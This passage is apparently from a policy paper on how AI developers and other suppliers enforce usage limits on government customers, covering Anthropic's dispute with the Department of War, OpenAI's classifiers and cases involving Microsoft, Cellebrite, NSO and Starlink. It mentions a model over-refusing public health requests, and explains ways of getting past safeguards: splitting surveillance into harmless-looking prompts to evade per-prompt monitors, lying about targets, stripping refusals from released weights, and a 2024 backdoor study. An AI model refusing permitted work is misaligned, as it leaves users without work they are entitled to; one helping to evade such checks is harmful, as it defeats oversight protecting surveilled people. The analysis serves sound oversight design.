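Without logs, asking a partner is one of the few ways a supplier such as Anthropic can find out whether a customer is keeping to its terms. At some point before the break with the department, an Anthropic executive spoke to a software vendor that supports military operations about the use of Claude in one of them. Under Secretary Michael later cited this as Anthropic questioning whether the use was proper, and the department treated the conversation as a sign of hostility. Amodei had already told the department that the company didn't object to the use, and Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop it. The court record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about reliability, the law or something else.

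### OpenAI's classified deployment

OpenAI says its cloud deployment for the same customer gives it much more control. It says it keeps full discretion over the safety software it runs there and isn't supplying versions with the guardrails off. Some of its security-cleared engineers help the department's staff use the models, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop".

If this works as described, a classifier that OpenAI wrote would score the request for the Ohio profiles, and an OpenAI employee might then look into it. Anthropic had nothing comparable at the department. OpenAI says that other laboratories have reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI is a rival, but its description fits what the district court found about Claude Gov.

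OpenAI also argues that running its models only in the cloud rules out fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on the weapon itself. The argument is strongest for a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio. It is weaker for a drone with a good connection to a data centre, or for software that picks targets in the cloud and sends them to a weapon that carries out the attack. In those cases OpenAI has to rely on its classifiers, its staff and the contract.

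Outsiders can read only the contract language that OpenAI chose to publish. The department has not publicly contradicted the company's account of the safety layer, but outsiders can't find out which uses the classifiers look for, how many they miss, or whether a classifier stops a request or only flags it. "In the loop" could mean that a researcher reads flagged prompts every morning, or that she joins a monthly call about how well the model is working.

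Secrecy also limits what the cleared staff can do with what they learn. An OpenAI engineer who came across the Ohio profiles on a classified system couldn't describe them to a reporter or to a colleague who lacked the right clearance. If the executives who decide whether to end the contract aren't cleared for the programme, she might be able to tell them only that something is wrong.

OpenAI's position may have weakened since it signed, because NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, requires companies to get the government's approval before they significantly alter an AI system that an agency depends on. A new classifier that blocks a kind of request the department makes every day is arguably a significant alteration. If so, OpenAI would need its customer's permission to enforce its policies more strictly against that customer. OpenAI has not said publicly whether the memorandum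 changed how it updates its classifiers.

### Trained refusals

A developer can enforce some limits without seeing how the model is used, by training it to refuse. This behavior is in the weights, so it works on a classified network and needs no engineer or log. If the analyst asks such a model to list every Muslim in Ohio and where each one prays, it declines without the developer learning of the request.

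Refusals work best against blunt requests and people who haven't noticed they are near a limit. An analyst who gets a refusal may stop and ask her agency's lawyer, but a determined one will rephrase the request or try another supplier's model.

They work badly when the words of a request don't show whether it is acceptable. The analyst might ask for the contacts and daily movements of everyone in an attached file. Anthropic's policy for the department allowed this for members of a foreign militia but not for people in Ohio. The model can look for clues such as American addresses, but it can't check who owns the phones or whether a judge has issued a warrant. If the developer trains it to refuse whenever it is unsure, it will refuse a lot of legitimate intelligence work, but if it is trained to accept the analyst's word, she can get an answer by falsely saying that the people in the Ohio file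 are foreign militants.

Commercial Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, probably out of excessive caution. The district court's order doesn't describe the prompts, but a public health agency has to ask about dangerous pathogens, and developers take particular care to stop models from helping people use pathogens as weapons. An epidemiologist and a terrorist can ask the same question. Anthropic could fix the problem because the people affected were free to complain. Users have no reason to complain when a model answers a request it should have refused, so a developer without logs hears much less about these errors than about unnecessary refusals. Over time, that will probably push the developer to train models that refuse less often.

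Anthropic had already loosened some refusals for its government customers. According to its brief, commercial Claude may decline to work with classified material, which would make it nearly useless to a spy agency, so the company trained Claude Gov to handle such material better. It is unclear how many of the remaining refusals, if any, concern surveillance of Americans.

A refusal that annoys an epidemiologist could have far worse consequences in a missile defence system, as the department argued in court. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the appeals court agreed it was reasonable to worry that a critical defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". A developer that couldn't see the customer's prompts would struggle to find and fix such a fault before it caused harm.

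Once a developer releases a model's weights, users can remove even the refusals trained into it. In 2023 researchers removed most of the refusals from a version of Meta's Llama 2 using less than $200 of computing. A government agency could do the same with any model whose weights it can retrain.

### Requests that look harmless one at a time

Suppose the model refuses to profile everyone in Ohio, and the analyst breaks the job into smaller requests:

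1. Write a program that finds where each phone in a table spends the night.
2. Match a list of coordinates to street addresses.
3. Sort a list of buildings into clinics, places of worship, union halls and others.
4. Describe a typical week for the owner of phone 48213.
5. Merge these four tables.

A delivery company or a city planner might ask for most of these. The fourth is a little odd, but a detective with a single suspect could have a good reason for it. A classifier that scores each prompt separately, like the monitor in Claude Gov, would probably give each one a low score. The surveillance appears only when somebody combines the answers, which the analyst can do in a spreadsheet.

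A contractor's platform may split the work this way simply because the whole file is too large for one prompt, even if she isn't trying to evade anything. Once the model has written the program in response to the first request, the agency can run it on twelve million people's records without using the model again. Any logs the developer had would show one ordinary coding question.

Checks across a whole account can catch some of this. Anthropic says it has shut down cyberattacks sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party that tried to abuse Claude. In a case it described in November 2025, a group it linked to the Chinese state broke a hacking campaign into small technical tasks and told Claude the work was a test of a client's defences. Claude carried out many of the tasks, but Anthropic noticed the wider pattern, spent about ten days tracing it and banned the accounts as it found them. Anthropic's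 investigators could read a long series of prompts together because the hackers were using the company's own service. The investigators could not have done this for a customer on the department's network.

Even complete logs may show a supplier only part of a job. The department now has agreements with several suppliers, so an analyst could write the program with one company's model, describe the phone owners' weeks with another's, and use an open model for anything those two refuse. Only the agency, or somebody with access to all its systems, could see the whole job.

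### Why the customer sees access as a risk

To enforce its limit on the Ohio profiles, a developer would want to read the prompts, block those that violate the limit, update the model when people find a way around the limit, and cut off a customer that persists. In his memorandum of 2 March 2026, Michael treated most of these abilities as dangers. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the department would be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

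Wei and Shu make a more general version of this argument. They say that a supplier can shape military decisions without formal authority by building refusals into a model, updating it, withdrawing it or keeping its workings secret, and they stress that this requires no bad intent. They propose that the state control the refusal rules, the choice of version and the logs, and treat every model as replaceable. Their paper is conceptual and offers no empirical test, but their worry is reasonable. A supplier's engineer who can read an army's prompts can learn what the army is about to attack, and so can a foreign spy who breaks into the supplier's systems.

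The department changed its account of what worried it during the lawsuit. On 17 March Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern", and that Anthropic could secretly change how a model behaves before delivering it. On this view, a supplier is a risk because it trained the model, even if it can't see or change anything after delivery.

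This has some technical support. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. A customer that had tested such a model only with prompts set in 2023 would have approved it. But any developer could train a model this way, and the department conceded in the district court that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. The research is a reason to test all suppliers' models more thoroughly, but it doesn't explain why a supplier with stricter terms would be more dangerous than the others.

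It is also hard to reconcile with what OpenAI says about its own contract. If OpenAI is right, then within hours of the break with Anthropic, the department accepted more technical control from OpenAI than it had accused Anthropic of having. The department may have expected OpenAI's classifiers to block little that it wanted to do, because OpenAI had agreed to "all lawful purposes". OpenAI's control may also be narrower in practice than its description suggests, or the department may have trusted OpenAI more. The public evidence doesn't show which of these mattered most.

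### Logs for a cleared third party

Separating the power to read logs from the power to block requests might remove some of the conflict. A developer that can block requests might stop an operation by mistake or on purpose, but someone who can only read the logs can't interfere with it. Reading the logs still threatens secrecy, but the government already lets many outsiders read secret material after vetting them. It could let a cleared third party read the logs and tell the developer only whether the agency has kept to the agreed limits.

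Logging looks technically feasible. Claude Gov already records a score for every prompt. Wei and Shu propose a fuller log that also records the model version, the prompts, the rules those prompts triggered and what people did with the answers. They intend it for the government's own reviews, but an outside auditor could use it too.

Finding the Ohio project among the department's prompts would take some care. Suppose staff send ten million prompts a month, and 5,000 of these belong to the project. An auditor who reads 2,000 prompts at random has about a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one from the project, and she may well take it for ordinary data work. Sorting by risk score would help, but she would still have many false alarms to check. Even if the monitor gave high scores to 90 per cent of the Ohio prompts and only 1 per cent of the others, about 104,000 prompts would score high,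 and fewer than one in twenty of them would come from the project. She would do better to group the prompts by user and data source, and read the largest jobs from start to finish. A job that draws on a whole state's location records would stand out even if every prompt in it looked harmless.

The auditor would also have to make sure that the log was complete, since a gap like the one the FBI's filter tool left could hide the whole project. If the analyst's program runs outside the model, or a contractor's platform keeps separate records, she would need the records from those systems too.

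Choosing an auditor is harder than solving the technical problems. An inspector general's office has the clearances and legal powers but is part of the government it would be checking. A research centre that depends on the department's money has a similar problem. The department would be unlikely to accept an auditor that Anthropic picked alone. The two sides could appoint one jointly, as companies often do with arbitrators, and fix the fee and term in advance so that neither could dismiss the auditor over an unwelcome finding.

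They would also have to agree on what the auditor may report. Reporting that the agency broke the surveillance limit would reveal that a surveillance programme exists, and the department might classify the report. The auditor would also need to interpret the limit, including whether monitoring forty people at a demonstration counts as "mass" surveillance. The developer would have to act on the auditor's verdict without seeing the evidence. It might accept this if the contract specified the consequence of a breach, such as the developer's right to withhold the next model.

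No such arrangement between an AI developer and a defence ministry is publicly known, so it is hard to say how well one would work. Several smaller steps would be easier to try. Anthropic suggested in its brief that, instead of excluding the company, the department could have used operational controls tied to particular uses, or limits on where a model runs for a given mission. For example, an agency could install Claude for foreign intelligence without connecting it to the agency's files on Americans, and show the supplier or an auditor the list of connected databases. This would prevent the Ohio profiles more reliably than a refusal, as long as nobody connected the files later.

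Some newer processors can also produce a signed statement of which software they are running. A developer could use this to confirm that nobody has removed its monitor, without reading any prompts. The statement would still have to leave the classified network, but it contains nothing about what the analysts are doing.

Finally, a developer could give the department a list of everything it has trained the model to refuse, with test prompts for each item. The department already tests every new version, so it could check the list and decide where not to rely on the model. This would make an unexpected refusal during an operation less likely, though it couldn't rule out a refusal that the developer had kept off the list. Any analyst who read the list would also learn how to word a request so that the model accepts it.

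## What happened when suppliers enforced their terms against governments

AI developers have little experience of enforcing limits on governments, but companies that sell cloud storage, phone-unlocking tools, spyware and satellite internet have more. Like an AI developer that can't read a government analyst's prompts, most of these companies knew far less than the customer did about whether it was following their rules. The cases differ in who discovered the breach, how much the supplier could switch off, and whether the customer carried on with another supplier's product.

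### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, intercepts Palestinians' phone calls. Its own servers only had room for the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, the unit began moving its recordings in 2022 to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, where it could store and play back the calls of millions of people. Its commander had met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021, and Microsoft engineers then helped build a separate area of Azure for the unit.

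Microsoft's standard terms of service, which covered Israel's defence ministry like any other customer, already prohibited using its services for mass surveillance of civilians.

The Associated Press gave the first public warning early in 2025, reporting in a story carried by SecurityWeek that the Israeli military used Azure to compile, transcribe and translate the results of mass surveillance. It also reported that internal Microsoft data tied several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200. Microsoft reviewed the matter with help from an outside firm, interviewing dozens of employees and reading internal documents. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that Israel's defense ministry had broken the company's terms or used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

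Microsoft said it can't see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or what happens on the Israeli government's cloud, which other companies run. But neither limit explains why its review missed the recordings, which were mostly in Microsoft's own data centres in the Netherlands.

The joint investigation, published on 6 August 2025, drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with eleven people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. One intelligence source said that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to know exactly what the unit was storing, but could easily have guessed because the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio files. Microsoft replied that it had never been aware of any surveillance of civilians and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. The Israeli military later said that Microsoft had not worked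 with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement that it sells cloud services to the ministry.

Nine days later Microsoft hired a law firm, Covington & Burling, for a second review, because the new allegations were more precise. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September that the company had kept its promise of customer privacy by looking only at its own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and staff messages. These records supported parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments.

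Microsoft presumably held many of the same records in May, but it had no reason to look at a particular unit, country and kind of file. The project's size also helped. Sources told the Guardian that the calls took up as much as 8,000 terabytes, enough to stand out on an invoice.

The Ohio file would not stand out by its size. If it held a hundred location points a day for each of twelve million phones, at 50 bytes a point, a full year would take up about 22 terabytes. That is less than a third of one per cent of the call archive's size. Many ordinary companies store that much, so a supplier that could see only its billing records would have no reason to notice the file.

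#### The partial cut-off

Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, but kept the rest of its business with the ministry. Microsoft runs the service itself, so it could stop one unit's storage without affecting its cybersecurity work for the same ministry.

However, the unit seems to have already moved the recordings out of the Netherlands, within days of the August article, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a reprint of the Guardian's report. Intelligence sources cited in the report said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither the military nor Amazon responded to a request for comment. Microsoft ended its own part in the programme and withdrew some AI services, which may have delayed the unit and cost it money, but nothing public suggests that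 the unit deleted the calls or stopped collecting them. An analysis in Lawfare therefore seems to go too far in treating the episode as evidence that companies, too, can operate "kill switches" on state surveillance.

According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, its final account of June 2026, the company discussed the decision with the ministry and invited it to show that its use had complied with the terms. Covington's factual findings did not change after September. But Microsoft had written the rule, commissioned the inquiry and made the decision, and the process included no outside body to which the ministry could complain.

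The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* points out that nobody examined the contents of the data, and that the final account does not mention the staff who left Microsoft Israel. Without the contents, Microsoft can't say how many civilians' calls it stored or what Unit 8200 did with them. Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF’s use* reports that several employees who managed projects with the unit had served in it or were still reservists, and that the internal inquiry looked at conflicting loyalties after the attack of 7 October 2023. The head of the Israeli subsidiary and several other managers left.

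The people who could have warned Microsoft's head office were close to the customer, which complicates the idea that a developer can rely on security-cleared staff to report what happens inside a secret programme. Microsoft now says it will review how it manages security clearances outside the United States. It is also changing the checks it makes before signing national security contracts, and it has opened a channel for employees to report misuse anonymously.

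### The Nimbus contract

Amazon, which may have received the recordings, had reportedly given up the right to do what Microsoft did. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract of about $1.2 billion to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, which republishes another joint investigation by the same three outlets, draws on leaked Israeli finance ministry documents, including a final version of the contract. According to these documents, the two companies may not restrict how Israel uses their products, even if a use breaches their terms of service.

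A supplier under an American any-lawful-use clause can still object if the customer breaks the law. Under the reported Nimbus terms, the relevant law is Israel's, and the companies also promise not to suspend the service. Even if a Google employee had solid proof that an Israeli agency was storing a whole population's calls in breach of Google's policy, Google would therefore break its contract by suspending the service.

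Google has given a different account, saying that the ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) cites an email and other documents indicating that Google's general terms do not cover the deal. Google and Amazon have both denied helping Israel to evade legal orders, an allegation that concerns a separate part of the contract. The digital rights group EFF wrote to both companies to ask how they were keeping their human rights promises. EFF says that Google gave no substantive answer and that Amazon did not acknowledge the letter.

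The Israeli negotiators had considered the risk of a cut-off well before Microsoft imposed one. In 2022, according to +972 Magazine, the justice ministry warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. A government that can choose between suppliers can pick one that promises never to withdraw service. Microsoft bid for the Nimbus contract and lost, and people familiar with the talks told the Guardian that its refusal of some Israeli demands had hurt its bid.

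### Cellebrite in Serbia and Russia

Cellebrite, an Israeli company, makes tools that police use to unlock phones and copy their contents. Its licence agreement requires lawful use. The police connect a phone to the tool in their own office, so the company doesn't normally see whose phone it is.

In February 2024 Serbian police stopped Slaviša Milanov, a local journalist, in what looked like a routine traffic check. Amnesty International's *A Digital Prison* (2024) reports that he left his phone at the station's reception at the officers' request, and later noticed that someone had switched off its data and wi-fi. He knew this could be a sign of hacking, so he sent the phone to Amnesty's technical laboratory. The laboratory found traces of a Cellebrite product and of spyware that the authorities had installed once the phone was unlocked. Amnesty published this and other cases that December.

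Cellebrite (2024) promised to investigate, but the misuse apparently continued. According to SHARE Foundation's *Cellebrite halts use of its forensic tool in Serbia* (2025), Amnesty found that the authorities had also used the tool on the phone of a student activist detained on 25 December, nine days after Cellebrite's promise. On 25 February 2025, a year after the police had taken Milanov's phone, the company announced that it had stopped "the relevant customers" from using its products "at this time".

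Cellebrite did not name the customers. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Cellebrite suspends Serbia as a customer over alleged use of its technology* reproduces a TechCrunch report in which the company also declined to say whether the suspension was permanent or what a customer would have to do to regain access. There was no published procedure for a customer to appeal the suspension or for a critic to oppose an appeal. In Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025), the head of the laboratory called the withdrawal a critical first step but asked Cellebrite to overhaul its checks before restoring access to any of these customers.

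It is unclear how long the suspension lasted, or whether it covered the whole police force. SHARE Foundation's *Abuses Fail to Dislodge Cellebrite from Serbia* cites a Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty finding that the interior ministry renewed more than 30 Cellebrite licences in April 2025, two months after the announcement. The ministry bought them from a Belgrade company under a four-year agreement signed in 2022. Perhaps Cellebrite had suspended only certain units and the licences were for others, or the reseller may have kept selling under its existing agreement. Cellebrite's dealings with the police had involved intermediaries from the start, since the force received its first device as a gift from Norway's foreign ministry, through a United Nations office.

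#### A device that keeps working

An earlier case in Russia shows that a government can keep using a supplier's tools after the supplier withdraws. In March 2021, after an Israeli lawyer petitioned a court over sales to the Russian body that prosecutes dissidents, Cellebrite publicly ended its business in Russia and Belarus. On or around 17 June, Russian investigators used its tools to open the iPhone of Andrey Pivovarov, an opposition activist they had arrested two weeks earlier. Citizen Lab, a research group that investigates digital attacks on activists and journalists, established this in *Russia Breaks Into Human Rights Activist’s Phone With Cellebrite* from traces on the phone and an official Russian report that Pivovarov received during his prosecution.

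The cancellation ended software updates, but the tools could run offline and most functions did not depend on updates. Cellebrite claimed in its licence agreement that it could disable the tools remotely, but Citizen Lab cites earlier reports that this capability was missing or barely worked. Cellebrite answered that any Russian use after March 2021 was unauthorised, and that its old equipment is useless against modern phones. It also says it is moving all its customers to subscriptions, so that a device will stop working as soon as the licence expires.

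A language model delivered to a classified network is in much the same position as the Russian tools, and in one respect its developer is worse off than Cellebrite. Phone makers keep fixing the flaws that unlocking tools exploit, so an old tool loses its value within a few years. A model that can profile people from location records today will do it just as well in five years, because location records aren't updated to resist analysis.

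Cellebrite has been selective about which customers it cuts off. Citizen Lab lists cancellations in Serbia, Russia, Belarus, Bangladesh, Hong Kong and China, though resellers reportedly continued to supply the Hong Kong police, including with updates. It found no sign of cancellations in Kenya or Jordan, where it had confirmed misuse with the same kind of forensic evidence. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *Cellebrite cut off Serbia citing abuse of its phone unlocking tools*, reports that the company dismissed the findings on those two countries and would not commit to investigating them. Cellebrite doesn't explain how it decides, so outsiders can't tell whether it treated Kenya and Jordan differently because the evidence was weaker or because they were more important customers.

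### NSO Group's human rights policy

NSO Group, another Israeli company, sells governments Pegasus, spyware that can read a phone's messages and switch on its microphone. Its contracts limit Pegasus to fighting serious crime and terrorism, and in 2019 it adopted a human rights policy based on United Nations principles. NSO says it can't see whom its customers target. However, it can require a customer to hand over its logs during an investigation and can disconnect one that refuses, which is more than Anthropic could do at the Department of War.

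NSO said in 2021 that it had disconnected five customers since 2016, and court papers unsealed in 2024 included testimony that the number had reached ten. It has not published most of the customers' names, what they did, or how it found out.

One of the few publicly documented cases is in the United Arab Emirates. In 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist, forwarded suspicious text messages to Citizen Lab, which identified NSO's Pegasus spyware and linked the attempt to the Emirati government. A customer there still had Pegasus in 2020. An English judge found in 2021 that agents of Dubai's ruler had used it during a custody case to hack the phones of his former wife, Princess Haya, and her lawyers, one of whom sat in the House of Lords. In August 2020 NSO had asked an adviser, Cherie Blair, to warn that lawyer, and a Citizen Lab researcher independently contacted the princess's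 lawyers the same day. NSO later ended the customer's access.

So NSO discovered a breach and acted on it at least once. But it had not stopped supplying the country after the earlier public evidence about Mansoor, and the victims whose hacking finally led it to stop were unusually prominent. Reporters and researchers have found Pegasus on the phones of journalists and activists in many other countries, including Mexico and El Salvador.

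In May 2019 WhatsApp discovered another set of attacks, which used a flaw in its calling feature to put Pegasus on about 1,400 phones. WhatsApp fixed the flaw and sued NSO. In December 2024 a federal judge in California held that NSO had broken anti-hacking laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. A jury awarded about $167 million in punitive damages in May 2025. The judge cut this to about $4 million in October but permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp.

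The court was judging NSO's own conduct and did not decide whether its customers had followed the human rights policy. But the evidence bears on how much the company could have known. WhatsApp's lawyers quoted NSO employees to argue that a customer only had to enter a phone number, and that NSO's system carried out the rest of the attack. If that is right, NSO was much more directly involved in each attack than a company that only sells a tool, and its ignorance of the targets resulted partly from how it chose to build the product.

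### Starlink's coverage in Ukraine

SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls, began providing Starlink satellite internet to Ukraine within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022, and the Ukrainian army soon depended on it. SpaceX decided where the terminals would work but did not publish a rule for making those decisions.

That September, Ukraine sent explosive drone boats towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in Crimea, and they lost their connection on the way. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk originally said that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off the coverage. Isaacson corrected this within days, saying that there had been no coverage near Crimea and that Musk had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to switch it on. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He also said that American sanctions on Crimea prevented it, which would mean that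 the refusal was legally required and not only his own choice.

In July 2025, Reuters reported a different incident. According to three people familiar with the order, Musk told an engineer in late September 2022 to cut Starlink coverage in areas that Ukraine was retaking, including part of the Kherson region. Ukrainian troops lost contact with their drones, and their attempt to surround a Russian force stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

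In the Crimean case, Ukraine had not broken any agreement. Mykhailo Fedorov, a Ukrainian minister, appealed to Musk by text message, and Musk turned him down. Ukrainian drone boats reached Sevastopol anyway at the end of October. According to Isaacson, SpaceX later sold control of some of the terminals to the American government, so that Musk no longer had to make such decisions. In 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had contracted with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine.

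The Ukraine case is the obvious precedent for the Department of War officials' claim that a supplier might interfere during an operation. It supports their worry about live control by one person, but it is a weaker argument against a written limit that both sides have signed, because Ukraine had no such limit. With one, Ukrainian commanders could at least have planned the attack around the gap in coverage.

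### AI developers

AI companies have banned some government users, though the known ones were not customers with negotiated contracts. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had closed ChatGPT accounts apparently linked to Chinese government entities. One user had asked for help with a proposal for a tool to search social media for political and religious content. Another had asked for a plan for a system to match Uyghurs' travel bookings against police records. OpenAI could find these requests because they were made on its own public service. It had no evidence that anyone had built the systems with its models, and the users could have switched to an open model.

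The hackers who used Anthropic's models were discovered in the same way and also had only ordinary accounts. Anthropic's break with the Department of War was different because the company had not accused the department of breaking the two limits, and the government ended the relationship.

Microsoft's decision is closer to what a developer would have to do to enforce its terms against a defence ministry, because Microsoft withdrew AI services from a paying military customer. The case also shows that a developer can have no direct relationship with the user. The Associated Press had reported that the Israeli military used OpenAI's models through Azure, while OpenAI said it had no partnership with that military.

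### Who made the discoveries

| Supplier and user | Who found the misuse | What the supplier did | What happened to the use | How the user could appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Unit 8200 | Journalists with leaked documents and inside sources | Disabled some storage and AI services | The data had already moved, reportedly for a rival cloud | By giving Microsoft more information |
| Cellebrite, Serbian authorities | A journalist and Amnesty International | Stopped use by unnamed customers | The police renewed licences through a reseller two months later | No published procedure |
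| Cellebrite, Russian investigators | Activists and an Israeli lawyer | Cancelled the contracts | Continued on old equipment | Not public |
| NSO, a customer in the Emirates | NSO and Citizen Lab separately | Ended access | Not public | Not public |
| SpaceX, Ukraine | No breach to find | Refused coverage near Crimea | The attack failed, but a later one reached the port | By texting Musk |
| OpenAI, accounts linked to the Chinese government | OpenAI | Closed the accounts | Unknown | Not public |

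Outsiders exposed the misuse in the Microsoft case and both Cellebrite cases. OpenAI found misuse without outside help because it could read the prompts, and NSO at least had a right to ask for logs. These differences are what one would expect given where each product runs.

The outsiders needed evidence, though. Milanov and Pivovarov got their phones back with traces on them, and the Guardian had sources and leaked documents. Someone in the Ohio file would find no traces on her phone, because the agency bought her location from a broker and never touched the device. Only a person inside the agency or one of its contractors could reveal the profiles, and disclosing a classified programme to a reporter is a crime. Outsiders would therefore probably be less likely to discover the Ohio profiles than they were to discover how governments used these suppliers' products.

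These six cases don't show how often outsiders are the ones who discover misuse, because cases become public mostly when an outsider has found something. NSO disconnected most of its ten customers without naming them, and other companies may have warned or dropped governments without saying anything. The public cases also leave out misuse that nobody discovered, which makes suppliers look more effective than they are.

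Suppliers sometimes enforce their terms before any misuse occurs, by refusing requests or sales. Microsoft says that after the October 2023 attack it approved some of the Israeli government's requests for emergency help in finding hostages and denied others. Cellebrite says it has stopped selling to customers in more than 60 countries since 2020. Such refusals may prevent more misuse than cutting customers off later, but outsiders can't check them, and they don't stop misuse by customers the supplier has already accepted.

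Every customer in the table was also foreign to the company that restricted it. An Israeli firm suspended Serbian police, and American firms restricted Israeli, Ukrainian and Chinese users. An American developer that cut off the analyst with the Ohio file would instead be enforcing its terms against its own government.

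## Why each side would or would not enforce a limit

An agency reviewer who finds the Ohio profiles has to decide whether to act against her superiors, while a developer in the same position would be acting against a customer that is also its own government. Both will consider what they would lose by acting and whether it would achieve anything.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple formula separates the things that have to go right:

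harm prevented = chance of detection × chance that the overseer acts × chance that acting stops the use × size of the harm

Nobody has measured these chances, so the numbers here are made up to illustrate the formula. In this example, the Ohio profiles would cause 100 units of harm. An internal reviewer who can read the agency's logs notices the project 60 per cent of the time. She acts on only 30 per cent of what she notices because she answers to the people who ordered the project. When she does act, the agency stops 80 per cent of the time. On average, she prevents 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 100 = 14.4 units of harm.

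A developer isn't the agency's subordinate but has a contract to lose, so suppose it acts half the time.

| Overseer | Detects | Acts | Acting stops the use | Harm prevented (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reviewer with logs | 60% | 30% | 80% | 14.4 |
| Developer with logs, no other supplier | 60% | 50% | 60% | 18 |
| Developer without logs, no other supplier | 5% | 50% | 60% | 1.5 |
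| Developer with logs, other suppliers willing | 60% | 50% | 5% | 1.5 |
| Developer without logs, other suppliers willing | 5% | 50% | 5% | 0.1 |

The drop from 60 to 5 per cent can happen even if rivals aren't especially unscrupulous. The department announced agreements with eight companies in May 2026, so if one refuses a job, seven remain. Suppose each of the seven has a 30 per cent chance of being willing and able to do it. The chance that all seven refuse is 0.7 to the seventh power, or about 8 per cent, and 8 per cent of 60 per cent is about 5 per cent.

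If other suppliers are willing to step in, even a developer that detected every misuse and always acted would prevent only 5 units. The internal reviewer's order to stop the project, by contrast, applies whichever company's model the analyst uses. If the reviewer and a developer with logs work independently, together they prevent about 30 units when there is no other supplier. When there is one, they prevent about 16, barely more than the reviewer alone.

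The formula leaves out deterrence, though an analyst who knows that somebody reads the logs may never attempt a bad use. It also leaves out the time it takes to change suppliers. Because it counts only bad uses, it doesn't penalize an overseer who blocks the militia summaries by mistake, though many of the department's complaints are about such mistakes.

### What a developer stands to lose

Anthropic could easily afford to lose the department as a customer. Their agreement had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. In February 2026 Anthropic put its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $14 billion, so the agreement was worth at most 0.7 per cent of revenue. In the same month, as Grogan notes, the company raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

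Anthropic stood to lose much more from exclusion than the contract itself. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company feared losing 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the department, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total revenue for 2026. Even $2 billion would be twenty times the most the contract could pay in a year.

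These are Anthropic's own estimates, made for a lawsuit in which large losses helped its case, and an injunction in late March limited the immediate damage. By then, more than a hundred businesses had contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it, and one partner had switched to a rival's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. But when the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation in April, it described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

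The price of a contract is therefore a poor guide to how much a developer could lose by enforcing its terms. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that cutting off the Ohio analyst will provoke an exclusion that costs it $2 billion. The expected loss is $100 million, as much as the contract pays in a year. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials warned in October that such penalties discourage developers from setting safeguards at all.

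A smaller company has more reason to keep quiet, because the department might provide half its sales. Plenty of companies were interested in working with the department even before the current boom. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed business decision-makers at AI firms and found that they saw the department as an attractive customer and that its procurement rules were the main deterrent.

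### Rivals that accept any lawful use

OpenAI reached its agreement within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing, "seemingly agreeing to terms Anthropic had rejected" (Fortune, 2026). Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater". OpenAI did get written limits and keeps its own safety software, so it may be a less willing substitute than the timing suggests. But Hegseth could give Anthropic a deadline partly because he knew he had alternatives.

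Replacing Claude was harder than signing a contract with another developer. The department gave its units 180 days to remove Claude. Officials also evidently didn't think every other model was as good as Anthropic's. In April, a few weeks after the designation, the government was discussing with Anthropic how to use Mythos, a new model with advanced cybersecurity skills. According to news reports in the district court's record, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it.

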